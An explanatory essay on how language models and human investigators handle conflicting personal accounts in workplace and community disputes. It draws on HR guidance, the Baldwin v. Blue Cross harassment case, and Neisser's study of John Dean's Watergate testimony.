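# How AI systems should handle conflicting personal testimony in workplace and community disputes

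## What a model is asked to do with conflicting accounts

Disputes at work, in clubs and in housing associations often depend on people's accounts, spoken or written, of what happened. Somebody has to collect these accounts, compare them and sometimes decide what to believe. Many people now give part of this work to a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An HR officer might paste in two statements about a Tuesday stock meeting and type only "Please summarize these for the file."

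In this fictional case, Wendy, a stock clerk, writes that her supervisor Carl called her useless and that everyone heard it. Carl writes that he called the stock count useless and did not mention Wendy. Wendy is the complainant, the person who makes the allegation, and Carl is the respondent, the person she makes it against. The instruction to "summarize" is vague because the officer may want a page for a folder, or may want to know who is right but not say so.

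### Eight tasks in one request

| Task | A sentence the model might write |
|---|---|
| Transcribe an interview | "He said I was useless. Everyone heard it." |
| Summarize | Wendy reports that Carl called her useless; Carl reports that he called the stock count useless. |
| Build a chronology | Tuesday, 10:15 (Wendy) or 10:40 (Carl): the remark. |
| List disagreements | They agree that Carl used the word "useless" and disagree about what he meant by it. |
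| Suggest questions | Ask each of them who stood nearest to Carl and what he was looking at. |
| Weigh credibility | Wendy's account is more believable because it has more detail. |
| Draft findings | Carl more likely than not called Wendy useless. |
| Recommend action | The company should open a disciplinary hearing. |

The model moves from recording to judging when it starts to weigh credibility, meaning how far an account deserves belief. A person with the statements and the interview recordings can check the output in every row before that one, except for suggested questions, which assert nothing but can still be bad questions. Nobody can check "Wendy's account is more believable" in that way, because the model added it and neither Wendy nor Carl said it. The draft finding goes further by concluding, under a stated standard of proof, whether an alleged event happened. The recommendation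 depends on matters in neither statement, such as the company's policy and what it did the last time.

The earlier tasks also involve judgment, though it is harder to notice there. HR Dive, a trade publication, quotes the employment lawyer Leighton Henderson on the risk that transcription software will confuse "nuh uh" with "uh huh", which would turn a denial into an admission. HRPA, the association of HR professionals in Ontario, gives the example of a "yes" that becomes a "no", and adds that a system with 99% accuracy could still make hundreds of mistakes in a three-hour interview. At about 150 words a minute, the interview would contain 27,000 words, and a 1% error rate would produce 270 mistakes. Most will be harmless, but the transcript won't show which ones matter. People may also be slower to question them. In an article that SHRM, the American association of HR professionals, republished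 in April 2025, the London lawyers Emily Knight and Daniel Gray observe that people see an automated note as more objective than a human notetaker's.

A summary can be correct in every word and still favor one side. If the model leaves out "everyone heard it", the officer loses a detail that points to other witnesses, who might corroborate the account. "Carl clarified that he meant the stock count" treats Carl's version as settled, and putting "Wendy claims" next to "Carl explains" has much the same effect. Carrera (2026), writing for the law firm Renne Public Law Group, tells investigators to stay alert to AI output that could skew credibility assessments or factual conclusions, and this sort of wording can do that. A chronology that gives the remark a single time hides the disagreement over whether it was made at 10:15 or 10:40. A suggested question such as "Why did Carl insult Wendy?"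 treats the allegation as proved.

Professional forms do not settle whether a summary should weigh the evidence, either. Acas' *Investigation report* (2026), a template from Britain's workplace advice and conciliation service, has separate headings for witness evidence, facts established, facts that the investigator could not establish, and a recommendation. But under witness evidence, the investigator must also explain how and why each statement did or did not support the findings. An officer who works from that template and asks for a summary may well expect some weighing, unlike one who wants a file note.

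Human investigators do not perform all of these tasks. In disciplinary matters, Acas tells them not to recommend a sanction, because only a disciplinary hearing should consider one. They can recommend formal action, informal action or no further action, and the conclusions in the report must be their own even if HR has advised them. Under the Association of Workplace Investigators' *Guiding Principles*, an investigator offers legal conclusions and recommends personnel actions only if the employer has asked for them. Whether a model should do less than a human investigator is a separate question.

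### Why accounts go wrong

Even if the officer had a perfect record of two accounts, the accounts themselves could still be wrong, because people forget and misremember without noticing. For example, a colleague may be sure that Carl made the remark at the start of the meeting, when the door log shows that he arrived twenty minutes late. Acas' *Conducting workplace investigations* (2019) gives fading memories as one reason for an employer to act promptly.

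Some witnesses were not in the room. A driver says that everyone in dispatch knows what Carl called her, but the driver heard it from Wendy. The driver's report is secondhand because it repeats what someone else said, whereas a firsthand report describes what the speaker saw or heard. If three drivers heard it from Wendy, the officer has three reports from a single source. Nearpass (2023) warned in *Controlling the Narrative*, a training session for workplace investigators, that an investigator cannot trust witnesses' statements if talk about the allegations has influenced them. Acas recommends confidentiality partly because it lowers the risk that witnesses will discuss their evidence or agree on what it should be.

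Accounts can also be motivated, meaning that the person giving the account has something to gain or lose by it. The only colleague who backs Carl is waiting for him to approve her transfer. Nearly every complainant and respondent has a motive too. Carl could get a warning, and Wendy may want a new supervisor. A motive therefore does little to help a model decide between their accounts, and it does not make either one untrue.

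People also revise what they remember. Two weeks after her first statement, Wendy adds that Carl pointed at her. This is a new detail, something a witness reports in a later statement but not in an earlier one. It is not a contradiction, which requires two statements by the same person that cannot both be true. Wendy would have contradicted herself if she had first written that she and Carl were alone, and later that everyone heard. The difference matters for software that flags "inconsistencies", because the word can cover a new detail, a contradiction or a disagreement between two people.

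Lying is only one explanation for conflicting accounts. People are honest when they say what they believe, and accurate when what they say matches what happened. The colleague who had the wrong time was honest but inaccurate. Lying means saying something you believe to be false, so a colleague who thinks Carl said nothing, but reports an insult to get him into trouble, is lying even if Carl did insult Wendy.

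Credibility has to cover both honesty and accuracy, but people often use the word for honesty alone. SHRM's *The Human Oversight Imperative* (2026) treats assessing credibility as judging whether someone is telling the truth, using signs such as tone of voice, omissions and contradictions. That leaves out the witness who is sincere but misremembers.

Wendy's and Carl's statements cannot both be accurate as they stand, so a model can write that at least one of them contains an error, but it cannot conclude from this that either person lied. Carl may have looked up from the count sheet at Wendy and said "this is useless". Both could then be honest, with Carl remembering a remark about the count and Wendy remembering one about herself.

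### Investigation tools in 2026

HRPA's list of what current tools can do is fairly representative of the field: instant transcripts, summaries of long transcripts, chronologies built from thousands of emails, flags for inconsistencies between witness accounts, suggested interview questions and drafts of parts of the report. It also includes detecting AI-generated exhibits, though HRPA later calls detection tools imperfect. Lawyers describe similar uses. Crossley, Freitag and Santesteban (2026), in the Canadian chapter of *HR Internal Investigations 2026*, mention notetaking, drafting and evidence review. Cochrane, Netherton and colleagues (2026), in the UK trends chapter of the same publication, mention summaries, chronologies and interview notes. Most of these tasks are forms of recording. Drafting the report is the obvious exception, and Crossley and colleagues insist that the conclusions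 in an AI-assisted draft must still come from the investigator's own analysis.

*SpeakUp launches AI tool for internal investigations* (Mitchell, 2026) reports on a product that combines many of these functions. SpeakUp Investigate, which went on the market in November 2026, links related allegations, flags contradictions across the case record, cites the source material for its findings and suggests interview questions. It also produces a live report that grows as the case develops. Nearly all of this is the company's own description, and Mitchell gives no figure for how often the flags are right. The citations look useful because they let an investigator go back and read what the witness said. The live report is more awkward, because HR staff and lawyers who share a case file could read a provisional finding before the last witness has spoken, and the Association of Workplace Investigators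 advises against communicating conclusions before an investigation is complete.

Professionals disagree about how much of a workplace investigation AI should handle. SHRM would leave interviews, credibility judgments and the decision about misconduct to people. Its article relies heavily on the founder of Clearbrief, a company in SHRM's own start-up program, whose software drafts the factual part of a report and highlights the places where a person has to decide. Henderson likewise says that AI cannot judge a witness's credibility. But the lawyers Knapp, Panek and Samuel (2025), in *Navigating The Use Of AI Tools In Workplace Investigations*, include interviewing witnesses and drawing conclusions among the things that a properly vetted tool can do. The California Public Agency Labor & Employment Blog notes that sellers already promote tools for comparing witness statements and detecting inconsistencies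 in testimony, and urges public employers to be cautious with them. Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, covers tools that are claimed to catch toxic managers early, before anyone complains, but this kind of workplace monitoring is a different task from handling conflicting accounts.

Estimates of how many investigators use AI vary. In HR Acuity's *Tenth Annual Employee Relations Benchmark Study*, an early 2026 survey of 274 organizations with at least 1,000 US employees, 46% used AI to draft reports, findings or documentation with human review. An overlapping 45% used it to summarize interview transcripts, and 22% used it to find gaps or suggest follow-up questions and further witnesses. HR Acuity sells case-management software, and 41% of the respondents are its customers. The figure is much lower in another vendor's report, Case IQ's *2026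 Investigative and Case Management Benchmark Report*, which covers more than 450 professionals in the United States and Canada. Of these, 29.9% use AI in case management and investigations, and 59.9% do not.

Organization size probably explains part of the gap, because Case IQ accepted organizations with as few as 100 employees. When SHRM surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025, 60% of extra-large organizations had AI in their HR departments, against 33% of small ones, and employee relations was among the areas that used it least. In HR Acuity's figures, the most common use is also the one closest to judgment. But the survey category combines findings with ordinary documentation, so we can't tell how many employers let a model draft the findings.

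### Workplaces and communities

Wendy and Carl's employer has power over both of them. It can suspend Carl, transfer either one, and make other staff talk. SHRM advises employers to have policies that require employees with relevant knowledge to cooperate. The employer also has to answer for how it uses that power. According to Acas' *Step 1*, a guide to deciding whether to investigate, British employment tribunals look at whether the employer followed the Acas code of practice fairly. American employers still have a legal duty to investigate harassment, as the law firm Day Pitney points out in *EEOC Rescinds Its 2024 Harassment Guidance* (2026), although the federal agency that enforces discrimination law withdrew its guidance in January. In disciplinary cases, Acas wants different people, where possible, to investigate, decide and hear any appeal, so several readers have a chance to catch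 a bad paragraph from a model.

Community groups distribute power differently from workplaces. In a homeowners' association, which runs the shared property in many American housing developments, the owners elect the directors, and the board can hire a manager who reports to it (Colorado Division of Real Estate, *HOA Complaints*, 2024). A resident with a complaint against a director may therefore have to take it to that director's colleagues, who are also the resident's neighbors. The Division suggests that unhappy owners stand for the board, remove directors or try mediation before they sue. CAMS, a company that manages associations, tells boards to stay out of disputes between neighbors, but an employer could not safely follow that advice with a harassment complaint. A club committee or a team of online moderators can usually expel a member but can rarely make anyone answer questions.

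Employers tend to have better records, such as emails, timesheets and camera footage. The State of Connecticut's *Most Common Homeowners Association (HOA) Complaints* lists incomplete records, mishandled complaints and conflicts of interest among the problems owners report. Online communities can have better records than a workplace. If the quarrel took place in a public channel, the log has the exact words, which nobody has for Wendy's stock meeting. But if it took place in private messages, the moderators may have only the screenshots each side chose to send.

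Workplaces have confidentiality rules, but they are not absolute. Acas says an employer can treat a breach as a disciplinary matter, while the Association of Workplace Investigators tells investigators to protect confidentiality but not to guarantee it. In Canada, the parties generally have no right to see the investigation records, according to Crossley and colleagues. Confidentiality duties also apply when people use software. Henderson advises employers to upload only anonymized material, even to a paid system with restricted access, and 56% of HR Acuity's respondents allow only approved, secured tools for confidential case content. A club secretary with a free chatbot account may have no such policy to follow.

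The gap in training between workplace and community settings is narrower than one would expect. SHRM says that workplace investigators have always probed for detail, organized competing accounts and assessed credibility. Yet American law requires no particular certification or training for the job, according to Constangy's *Eight keys to an effective workplace investigation*. HR Acuity found that the share of organizations with at least annual investigation training fell from 57% in 2019 to 27% in 2025, and that 38% have no required investigation process. Still, an untrained HR officer usually has a policy to read and a manager or lawyer to ask. The treasurer of a housing association who pastes two neighbors' emails into a model may have nobody else to consult, and can send the model's opinion of who is more believable straight to the members' mailing list.

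## A harassment complaint with no other witness: how investigators weigh two accounts

Wendy could point to colleagues who might have heard Carl, but many complainants have no possible witnesses. Suppose an employee, Nadia, reports that her supervisor Greg made sexually explicit remarks to her in a one-to-one meeting, and Greg denies it. Shana Bridgeman, a Florida lawyer who conducts workplace investigations, told SHRM in August 2026 that clients ask her about this kind of case more than any other. Many of those clients find no violation because the complainant has nothing to back up her account. Bridgeman calls that a mistake, because an investigator can sometimes decide between two accounts without corroboration.

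Investigators weigh the two accounts using a fairly standard list of factors. *EEOC Provides Employers With Key Workplace Investigation Tips* (2024), by the law firm Fisher Phillips, gives five that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the American agency that enforces employment discrimination law, recommended in 1999: corroboration, plausibility, motive to falsify, past record and demeanor. Investigators often also consider how consistent and detailed each account is. Judges and juries weigh witnesses in much the same way, so these factors are not specific to harassment.

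A real dispute much like Nadia and Greg's reached the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia. In *Susan Baldwin versus Blue Cross/Blue Shield of Alabama*, Judge Carnes (2007) recounts the facts largely as Baldwin told them, because the court had to take the evidence in the light most favorable to her. Baldwin, a marketing representative, said that her manager, Scott Head, propositioned her on the night of a company banquet in July 2001, and again a few days later in his office with the door closed. She complained to human resources that November. Head admitted using one vulgar nickname for a male colleague and denied the rest. The company's investigators also interviewed three other people from the office. One had heard offensive language, but none of them otherwise supported her charges. The court never decided whether Head had done what she said.

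### Corroboration

Bridgeman tells investigators to exhaust every source of corroboration before they weigh anything else. Even a private meeting often leaves evidence, such as a text message from that afternoon, a camera recording, an email thread or a journal entry. Investigators can also ask whether Nadia told anyone at the time and whether Greg has said similar things to other employees.

Suppose Nadia texted a friend forty minutes after the meeting and described what Greg had said. The friend did not hear the conversation and so is not a second witness, and if Nadia misheard Greg, the text repeats her mistake. The text is useful mostly because of its date. If the company put Nadia on a performance plan three weeks later, and she did not see it coming, the plan cannot be her reason for sending the text. The text also records her account before she spent weeks discussing it with other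 people.

The lack of an early report is much weaker evidence, because people have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Baldwin waited more than three months to complain, and explained that she feared for her job and her chances of promotion. But she had told at least two co-workers about the propositions in the meantime, and an investigator who asks only who saw what happened can miss leads like that.

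Investigators can easily corroborate the wrong part of an account. A calendar entry shows that Nadia and Greg met at three o'clock, but Greg doesn't dispute that. Acas gives the example of an employee who says his manager called him names in private and was also aggressive in emails. The investigator collects three months of their emails and asks the manager about the tone. The emails can show how the manager wrote, and they may make the claim about private insults somewhat more believable, but they don't show that he made them.

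In *Making Credibility Determinations in HR Investigations*, Segal warns that witnesses whose accounts match too perfectly may have coordinated them.

A model that sees only text can be a real help here if it has the documents. It can line up the text message, the calendar and both statements, and note which part of which account each item supports. It can't know about a message that nobody uploaded, and it usually can't tell from the words in a screenshot whether the image is genuine. If the file contains only two statements, the most useful thing it can produce is probably a question for Nadia about whom she told, and when.

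### What the accounts show by themselves

Plausibility is an easy test to pass. Bridgeman asks only whether the allegation fits with what the investigator has learned about the office and the people in it. If Greg was on a plane at three o'clock, Nadia's account fails unless she has the time wrong, but it doesn't fail merely because Greg is "not the type".

Expectations about how a victim should behave cause particular trouble. By Baldwin's account, after Head propositioned her in his office, she asked if he needed her for anything else, took a couple of M&Ms from the jar on his desk, sat down and talked about the weekend. This fits her approach at the time, which Carnes reports was to "just go along to get along," but someone who expects a harassed employee to walk out will find it hard to believe. A model judging plausibility from text has to fill the gaps with assumptions about how offices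 and people usually work, so the investigator should have it identify the fact that counts against the account. If it can identify only that most people would have left the room, the objection is weak.

An investigator learns little about who is right from finding that both people have a motive to lie. As with Wendy and Carl, both may have one here: Greg could lose his job, and Nadia may be expecting a bad review. A fact helps us choose between two accounts only if we would expect to see it more often when one of them is true than when the other is. Greg would want to keep his job whether or not he made the remarks, and an innocent supervisor would deny them just as a guilty one would. Nadia could also be expecting a bad review whether or not her complaint is true.

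The same motive can also support opposite stories. Carnes writes that Baldwin began to rethink her silence because of disputes over clients and a bonus check for $2,000 when she expected $3,000, not because the harassment had increased. The disputes may have left her with a grudge and a reason to make things up, or they may have been more than she would tolerate after already putting up with a great deal. An investigator can't determine which from the check.

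Motive is more useful for weighing the accounts of other witnesses, because their stakes differ. A report of a similar remark is weaker evidence from a colleague who dislikes Greg than from one who gets on well with him. Acas tells investigators to ask tactfully about a witness's relationship with anyone involved, since it can strengthen a statement as well as weaken it. A model can do some of this from the file, but only for motives that somebody wrote down. HR is more likely to have a record of Nadia's performance than of Greg's hopes for promotion, so the model may list her motive and miss his.

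The next factor is internal consistency, or whether an account contradicts itself within one interview or across several. Bridgeman recommends returning to the key topics from different angles, concentrating on the core of the account, and letting the witness explain a discrepancy before holding it against them. Nadia changes only a minor detail if she moves the remark from the start of the meeting to the end, but she changes the core if she first says that Greg commented on her body and later says that he made no comment about her at all. Honest people do not tell a story identically each time, and later experiments on changed statements give investigators more reason for caution.

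Judging accounts by their consistency also favors the person with less to say. A denial such as "I never said that" contains few details that could change, whereas Nadia has to describe a room, a conversation and a sequence of events. The number of interviews also matters. An investigator who questions Greg three times but accepts Nadia's first statement as it stands gives only Greg the chance to contradict himself.

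Comparing versions of a text is the part of this work that best suits a language model, but the model can compare only the versions it is given. Acas lets interviewees amend their statements, and says that if an amendment seems to contradict what the person said in the meeting, the report may need to include both the original and the amended version. If an officer pastes in only the final statement, the model can't find any contradiction between the two. The model should also quote the two passages it flags as conflicting, because an apparent inconsistency may be a detail that Nadia added or that the notetaker left out the first time.

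Detail is most valuable when someone can check it. Suppose Nadia remembers what Greg was wearing, what he said just before the remark, and that his phone rang just after it. If the call log shows a call to Greg at 3:20, when Nadia says his phone rang, she was at least right about something she could not easily have guessed. Detail that no one can check is easy to overrate. It often makes an account seem more believable, perhaps rightly, but some people are better at describing things, a liar can invent a ringing phone, and a person who says that nothing happened has no event to describe. A model can pick out the checkable details and leave the rest unscored, because calling Nadia's account "rich and specific" mostly describes her writing.

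### Past record and demeanor

An earlier finding that Greg made explicit remarks to another employee would make Nadia's account more likely, because it would show that he had done this kind of thing before. A finding that he padded his expenses would not help much. The 1999 EEOC list mentioned only the alleged harasser's history, but investigators sometimes look at the complainant's history too. Either record can mislead. A clean record may mean only that nobody complained, and neither Head nor Baldwin had any reported incidents before this dispute. If Nadia made a complaint two years ago that an investigator could not resolve, the old file may call it "unsubstantiated", which a hurried reader or a model can easily misread as "false". The model also depends on HR to supply both people's records. Giving it Nadia's old complaint without Greg's disciplinary file would be worse than giving it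 neither.

Demeanor comes last because it is the weakest factor. Bridgeman says it measures how a person appears, not what happened. Most people, including experienced professionals, cannot reliably detect deception by watching someone. A liar can be calm, and an honest witness can look evasive because the interview is stressful or they fear retaliation. Culture, personality and mental health also affect how people come across. Bridgeman gives demeanor a supplemental role at most and says some experienced investigators ignore it.

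Fisher Phillips reports that state agencies and some investigators' organizations in California generally discourage using demeanor to assess credibility. Writing about the United States, Mesco, Ayers and colleagues call physical demeanor "inherently unreliable", though they still see reasons to interview people in person, such as building rapport. Acas says that an investigator who notices discomfort could ask about it sensitively, but should avoid judging people by their body language. The Association of Workplace Investigators is more favorable to using demeanor. Its principles, last revised in 2014, recommend interviews in person where feasible and describe the interview as a unique opportunity to assess credibility.

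So a model that cannot see Nadia or Greg does not lose much. The bigger risk is that it will read about their demeanor in the interviewer's notes. One of the Blue Cross investigators wrote that a witness's answers seemed "rehearsed". She later testified that they had not seemed rehearsed, but that he had arrived knowing what the questions would be about. A model given the notes in 2001 would have had the first impression without the correction. If the notes on Nadia say "nervous", the model should attribute the word to the person who wrote it and draw no conclusion from it.

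### Putting the factors together

Bridgeman says the factors interact and are not a checklist. She describes a case where they could support a finding without corroboration. In that case, the complainant's account is plausible, detailed and consistent, and the complainant has no apparent motive to invent it. The respondent's denial is vague and conflicts with other known facts.

That seems right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the last item. If Greg says the meeting never took place and the door log shows him going in, there is outside evidence against him. Without the log, Nadia's advantage is mainly that she tells her story well. People who are articulate or have thought an account through tend to make it plausible, consistent and detailed, whether or not it is true. An investigator who treats these qualities as three separate points in her favor is probably counting the same thing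 more than once. A model that scores each factor out of ten and adds the scores would make this mistake every time and produce a total that looks precise.

### What investigators owe both sides

The factors are of little use if the investigator collected the accounts badly. The Association of Workplace Investigators says an investigator should be impartial and should be seen as impartial by the people involved. Employers should not unduly influence the investigation. When an officer uses a model to summarize the accounts, simply choosing what to paste can influence the result. If the officer pastes in Nadia's ten-page statement and a two-line email from Greg, the summary will be lopsided even if the officer wanted a fair one.

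The Association prefers open questions, which let a witness answer fully. "Talk me through the meeting" lets Nadia say things the investigator did not expect, while "Did Greg make a sexual comment?" suggests the answer. Acas contrasts "What did you think of his reaction?" with a leading question about whether he was perhaps overreacting. Closed questions are still useful for specific facts, such as the time someone left the room.

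Both parties should also get a chance to correct or challenge statements that contradict theirs, and the Association tells investigators to seek specific admissions and denials. If the investigator only asks Greg whether he harassed Nadia, he can say little more than "no, never", which will look vague next to her account. If the investigator puts the alleged words to him, he can deny them, admit some of them, or say that he was repeating a customer's complaint. A model should therefore check what Greg was answering before it calls his denial vague. Often there will be no such exchange to check, because the officer has only two written statements. Acas considers written statements of limited use when there are doubts about an account or the witness needs to be questioned further.

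Acas discourages anonymous witness statements because a respondent cannot effectively challenge evidence without knowing who gave it. Its guide reserves anonymity for witnesses who genuinely fear reprisals. A summary that replaces every name with "a colleague" could create the same problem even if nobody decided to grant anonymity.

The investigator must then explain the result. The Association of Workplace Investigators wants a record of the steps taken and how the investigator reached a decision. Bridgeman says that "I believed the complainant" does not count as a credibility finding, because it gives no reasons. The investigator might do better to write that Nadia's account matched a text she sent that afternoon and stayed the same across two interviews, and that Greg contradicted his own earlier statement. The investigator should also set out the evidence on Greg's side and explain why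 it was not enough.

She also warns against writing the report as an argument for a conclusion already reached. Language models make this mistake very easy to make. An officer who asks why Nadia is more credible will get a fluent list of reasons, and could get an equally fluent list for Greg by changing the name. Reasons produced this way aren't a record of how anyone decided. Bridgeman's remedy for confirmation bias is to ask at each stage what evidence would change your mind, and then to find out whether it exists. A model could help with the first step, identifying what that evidence would be.

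British practice is similar. Acas tells employers to gather evidence from all sides and warns that decisions made without a reasonable investigation are likely to be unfair. Where possible, the investigator should be someone not involved in the case. Acas's guide is more specific about paperwork than the Association's: interviewees should check and sign their statements soon after the meeting, and if someone refuses to sign, the investigator includes the statement and records the refusal. Acas also allows one person to both investigate and decide a grievance, and Nadia's complaint would probably begin as a grievance.

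### What American law requires

American employers have another reason to investigate properly. In two cases from 1998, *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, the Supreme Court gave employers a defense when an employee sues over a supervisor's harassment. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities it provided. An employer cannot use this defense if the harassment included a tangible employment action, such as a demotion.

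Baldwin argued that Blue Cross had not investigated reasonably. The human resources chief never interviewed her and took no notes when he interviewed Head. The other interviews were separate from Head's but took place in the same restaurant while he was being questioned. The investigators discussed the results on the drive home and, in her view, gave too little weight to the note about rehearsed answers.

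Carnes rejected all of this. An employer's investigation must be reasonable in the circumstances and aim at "a reasonably fair estimate of truth", but it doesn't have to be anything like a trial. Carnes added that an adequate remedy would make up for a defective process. The standard is fairly undemanding, and an investigation could meet it and still reach the wrong answer.

The passage in *Baldwin* on conflicting accounts matters most for Nadia. An employer does not have to believe a complainant's uncorroborated statements if the alleged harasser disputes them, unless the circumstances would make it unreasonable not to. Summaries can easily omit that exception. The ruling also leaves employers free to believe an uncorroborated complainant, because the defense does not favor either side in advance. An officer or model that cites *Baldwin* as a reason to dismiss Nadia's complaint for lack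 of corroboration is treating disbelief as required when the ruling only permits it.

The court also held that Baldwin had complained too late to win. That rule decides who bears the legal consequences of delay. It is not evidence that someone who complains late is lying, since the judge assumed for the appeal that much of Baldwin's account was true.

Blue Cross had offered Baldwin joint counseling with Head or a transfer to Birmingham. She refused both, and the company fired her. A commentary on FindLaw objects that the company never disciplined Head and that the ruling badly weakens protection for harassment victims in the three states. The worry is fair because an employer that cannot tell what happened may still choose an arrangement that burdens the complainant more than the respondent.

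Until recently employers also had detailed federal advice. The EEOC approved new harassment guidance in 2024 that ran to nearly 200 pages and included more than 70 examples, according to Michigan Public's *Trump's EEOC strikes harassment guidance amid debate over transgender protections* (2026). The commissioners voted 2–1 to rescind it on January 22, 2026 (EEOC, 2026). A Texas court had already struck out the parts on sexual orientation and gender identity, but the vote covered the entire document, as Paretti notes in *EEOC Rescinds Enforcement Guidance on Harassment*.

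The 2024 guidance had already dropped the 1999 list of credibility factors, so the vote did not remove them. As Fisher Phillips noted at the time, the guidance said only that investigators might have to assess credibility and should be trained to do it. The vote did remove other advice, such as how soon to open an investigation. The guidance treated an investigation opened one day after a complaint as prompt, and one opened after two months as very likely not prompt.

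None of the guidance had the force of law. Title VII, the federal statute against employment discrimination, is still in place, along with the Supreme Court's decisions and state and local harassment laws. Paretti adds that employees can still sue if the EEOC does not take up their case. The standard of a reasonably fair estimate of truth, which the 2024 guidance used to define an adequate investigation, also remains in *Baldwin*.

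Small employers may notice the loss most. Craig Leen, an employment lawyer, said in the Michigan Public story that firms without legal departments depend on the EEOC for guidance and training. Some of them will now ask a chatbot, and a model whose training data predates 2026 may present the withdrawn document as current.

### When to leave the question open

After gathering the evidence, the investigator decides whether it meets a standard of proof. Many workplace investigations use the preponderance of the evidence, which the Association of Workplace Investigators explains as whether it is more likely than not that the alleged incident occurred. British investigators call this the balance of probabilities. Anything above even odds is enough, so an investigator can properly find against Greg while still having serious doubts.

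If the allegation is no more likely to be true than false, it is not proved. The evidence may show that Greg probably did not make the remarks, or it may not show much either way. Fisher Phillips advises employers to tell the complainant at least whether the investigation found the allegations "substantiated" or "unsubstantiated", and "unsubstantiated" covers both cases.

The Blue Cross case shows how easily people switch between these conclusions. On the drive home, the investigators provisionally concluded that Baldwin's charges had no merit, because they had heard nothing to support them. The head of human resources then told Baldwin that the company lacked sufficient evidence to fire Head. According to the FindLaw commentary, the company considered the evidence "inconclusive". "No merit" is a much stronger claim than the other two, and it does not follow from three colleagues' silence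 about what happened behind a closed door.

Acas urges investigators to reach a conclusion if they can. It sorts the evidence into uncontested facts, contested facts, and claims the investigator cannot substantiate. The report can state uncontested facts as they are. For a contested fact, the investigator decides whether the balance of probabilities justifies preferring one version, and explains why. For an unsubstantiated claim, the investigator considers whether more investigation would be reasonable, or reports that they cannot draw a conclusion. Bridgeman accepts an inconclusive result when the accounts are equally plausible and no corroboration favors either one, and says this is not a failure of the investigation.

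In Nadia's case, the text to her friend and a second employee's report of similar remarks would probably justify a finding against Greg. An inconclusive finding would be right if the investigator had instead asked Nadia whom she told, spoken to the people Greg supervises, asked him about the alleged remarks and checked the records, but both accounts had stayed consistent and nothing favored either one. That finding would be premature if nobody had taken those steps, which is likely when a model receives two statements and a request for a conclusion.

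An inconclusive finding neither clears Greg nor means that Nadia lied. Acas says that an employee suspected of making a malicious complaint should usually get the benefit of any doubt. The employer can still act. Bridgeman suggests training, monitoring or schedule changes. For an employer that sees hostility but can't tell whether there was harassment, Carnes approved a first step of warning the alleged harasser, counseling both people and monitoring. A model that drafts the result should write that the evidence does not establish whether Greg made the remarks, and list what the investigator checked. It should not write that Nadia's complaint was unfounded, because nobody made that finding.

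## John Dean and the Watergate tapes: what people remember of conversations

Nobody recorded Nadia's meeting with Greg, so an investigator cannot compare either account with what they said. Psychologists had a rare chance to make that comparison with John Dean, President Richard Nixon's former White House lawyer. In 1973 Dean testified to a US Senate committee about private conversations without knowing that Nixon had taped them. *John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares parts of his testimony with the transcripts.

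In June 1972, police had arrested five men in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building, where they planned to tap the telephones on Nixon's behalf. Dean's job was to keep the investigation away from the White House. A year later he described this cover-up to the senators in a 245-page statement that recounted dozens of meetings. He had no diary or notes, so he went through old newspaper clippings and tried to remember what he had been doing when each story appeared. His statement was so detailed that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". Dean claimed to remember only the gist of conversations, not the exact words.

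Neisser could check only two of the conversations in detail, because most of Dean's meetings were out of the recorder's range or had no full published transcript.

### What Dean got wrong

On September 15, 1972, a grand jury indicted the five burglars and two organizers but nobody more senior. Dean expected praise when Nixon called him in that afternoon. He testified that Nixon asked him to sit down, said the chief of staff, Robert Haldeman, had kept him informed of Dean's work, and told Dean he had done a good job. Nixon, he said, was pleased that the case had stopped with Gordon Liddy, one of the organizers. Dean also remembered replying that others had done harder things and that the matter might one day unravel.

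The transcript of the meeting's opening contains almost none of this. Nixon remarked that Dean had had quite a day and asked how it had ended up. Dean gave no warning, and later he predicted that "nothing is going to come crashing down to our surprise". Nixon did eventually compliment him on "putting your fingers in the leaks", but Dean forgot this and instead remembered a compliment that Nixon had not given him.

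Senator Howard Baker pressed Dean for Nixon's exact words. Dean avoided some questions and admitted he could not recall one important remark. When Baker persisted, Dean agreed that a compliment he attributed to Nixon was "close to the exact language". He also insisted he had told Nixon the matter was "contained", a word that appears nowhere in the transcript. Neisser thinks the questioning may have made Dean more believable overall, because he seemed to remember the meaning of conversations and an occasional exact phrase.

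Dean remembered the meeting of March 21, 1973, much better. He had prepared a report for Nixon on how serious the situation had become, and he talked for most of the first hour. His testimony accurately conveyed the substance of that hour, including his remark about a cancer close to the presidency, which he had planned the day before. But he made the remark more dramatic for the senators by adding that the cancer would kill the President if nobody removed it.

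Haldeman then joined the meeting, and Dean remembered almost nothing of what followed. Nixon said both before and after Haldeman came in that they could get a million dollars for the burglars, who were demanding money. Dean remembered the million dollars but placed the discussion on March 13, eight days too early. He described Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman to say that the money was no problem, but the transcript for March 13 has no such remark.

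### Motivated memory and lying

Neisser doesn't think Dean was lying about the September meeting. Dean and Haldeman had discussed the cover-up openly in front of Nixon, so the real conversation was as damaging to the President as the one Dean described. When asked about one remark, Dean also admitted he could not recall it, though it would have been easy to say yes. In Neisser's view, Dean remembered the meeting as he thought it should have gone. He had wanted praise, and by the following June he wished he had warned the President.

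This is motivated memory, in which a person's wishes or self-image change what they remember. The person reports the memory sincerely, so even if it is inaccurate, it is not a lie.

Such errors do not have to help the person's case. Dean's false memory of Nixon praising him made his own role in a crime seem larger. An investigator who considers only what each person could gain from the finding will miss these errors. For example, Greg may sincerely remember ending the meeting with encouragement because he thinks of himself as a supportive manager. He could remember it that way whether or not he made the explicit remarks.

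Dean's errors may not all have been honest. Neisser allows that Dean may have deliberately misrepresented his optimistic predictions, and that he may have vouched for exact wording because he feared the senators would otherwise dismiss everything he said. A model with both the testimony and the tape can report that they differ, but the difference alone does not show why.

### How Dean could still be right

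Despite these errors, Dean was right about the cover-up. Nixon knew about it, wanted it to succeed and was willing to pay for silence. Courts sent the most senior members of the White House staff to prison, and Nixon resigned.

Neisser explains this as "repisodic" memory, his term for a memory that seems to be of one event but represents a series of similar ones. Nixon brought up the million dollars repeatedly, and Dean remembered it as a single scene, with details such as a date and a chair. Neisser argues that Dean had learned what many meetings had in common and expressed it in scenes that had not happened quite that way.

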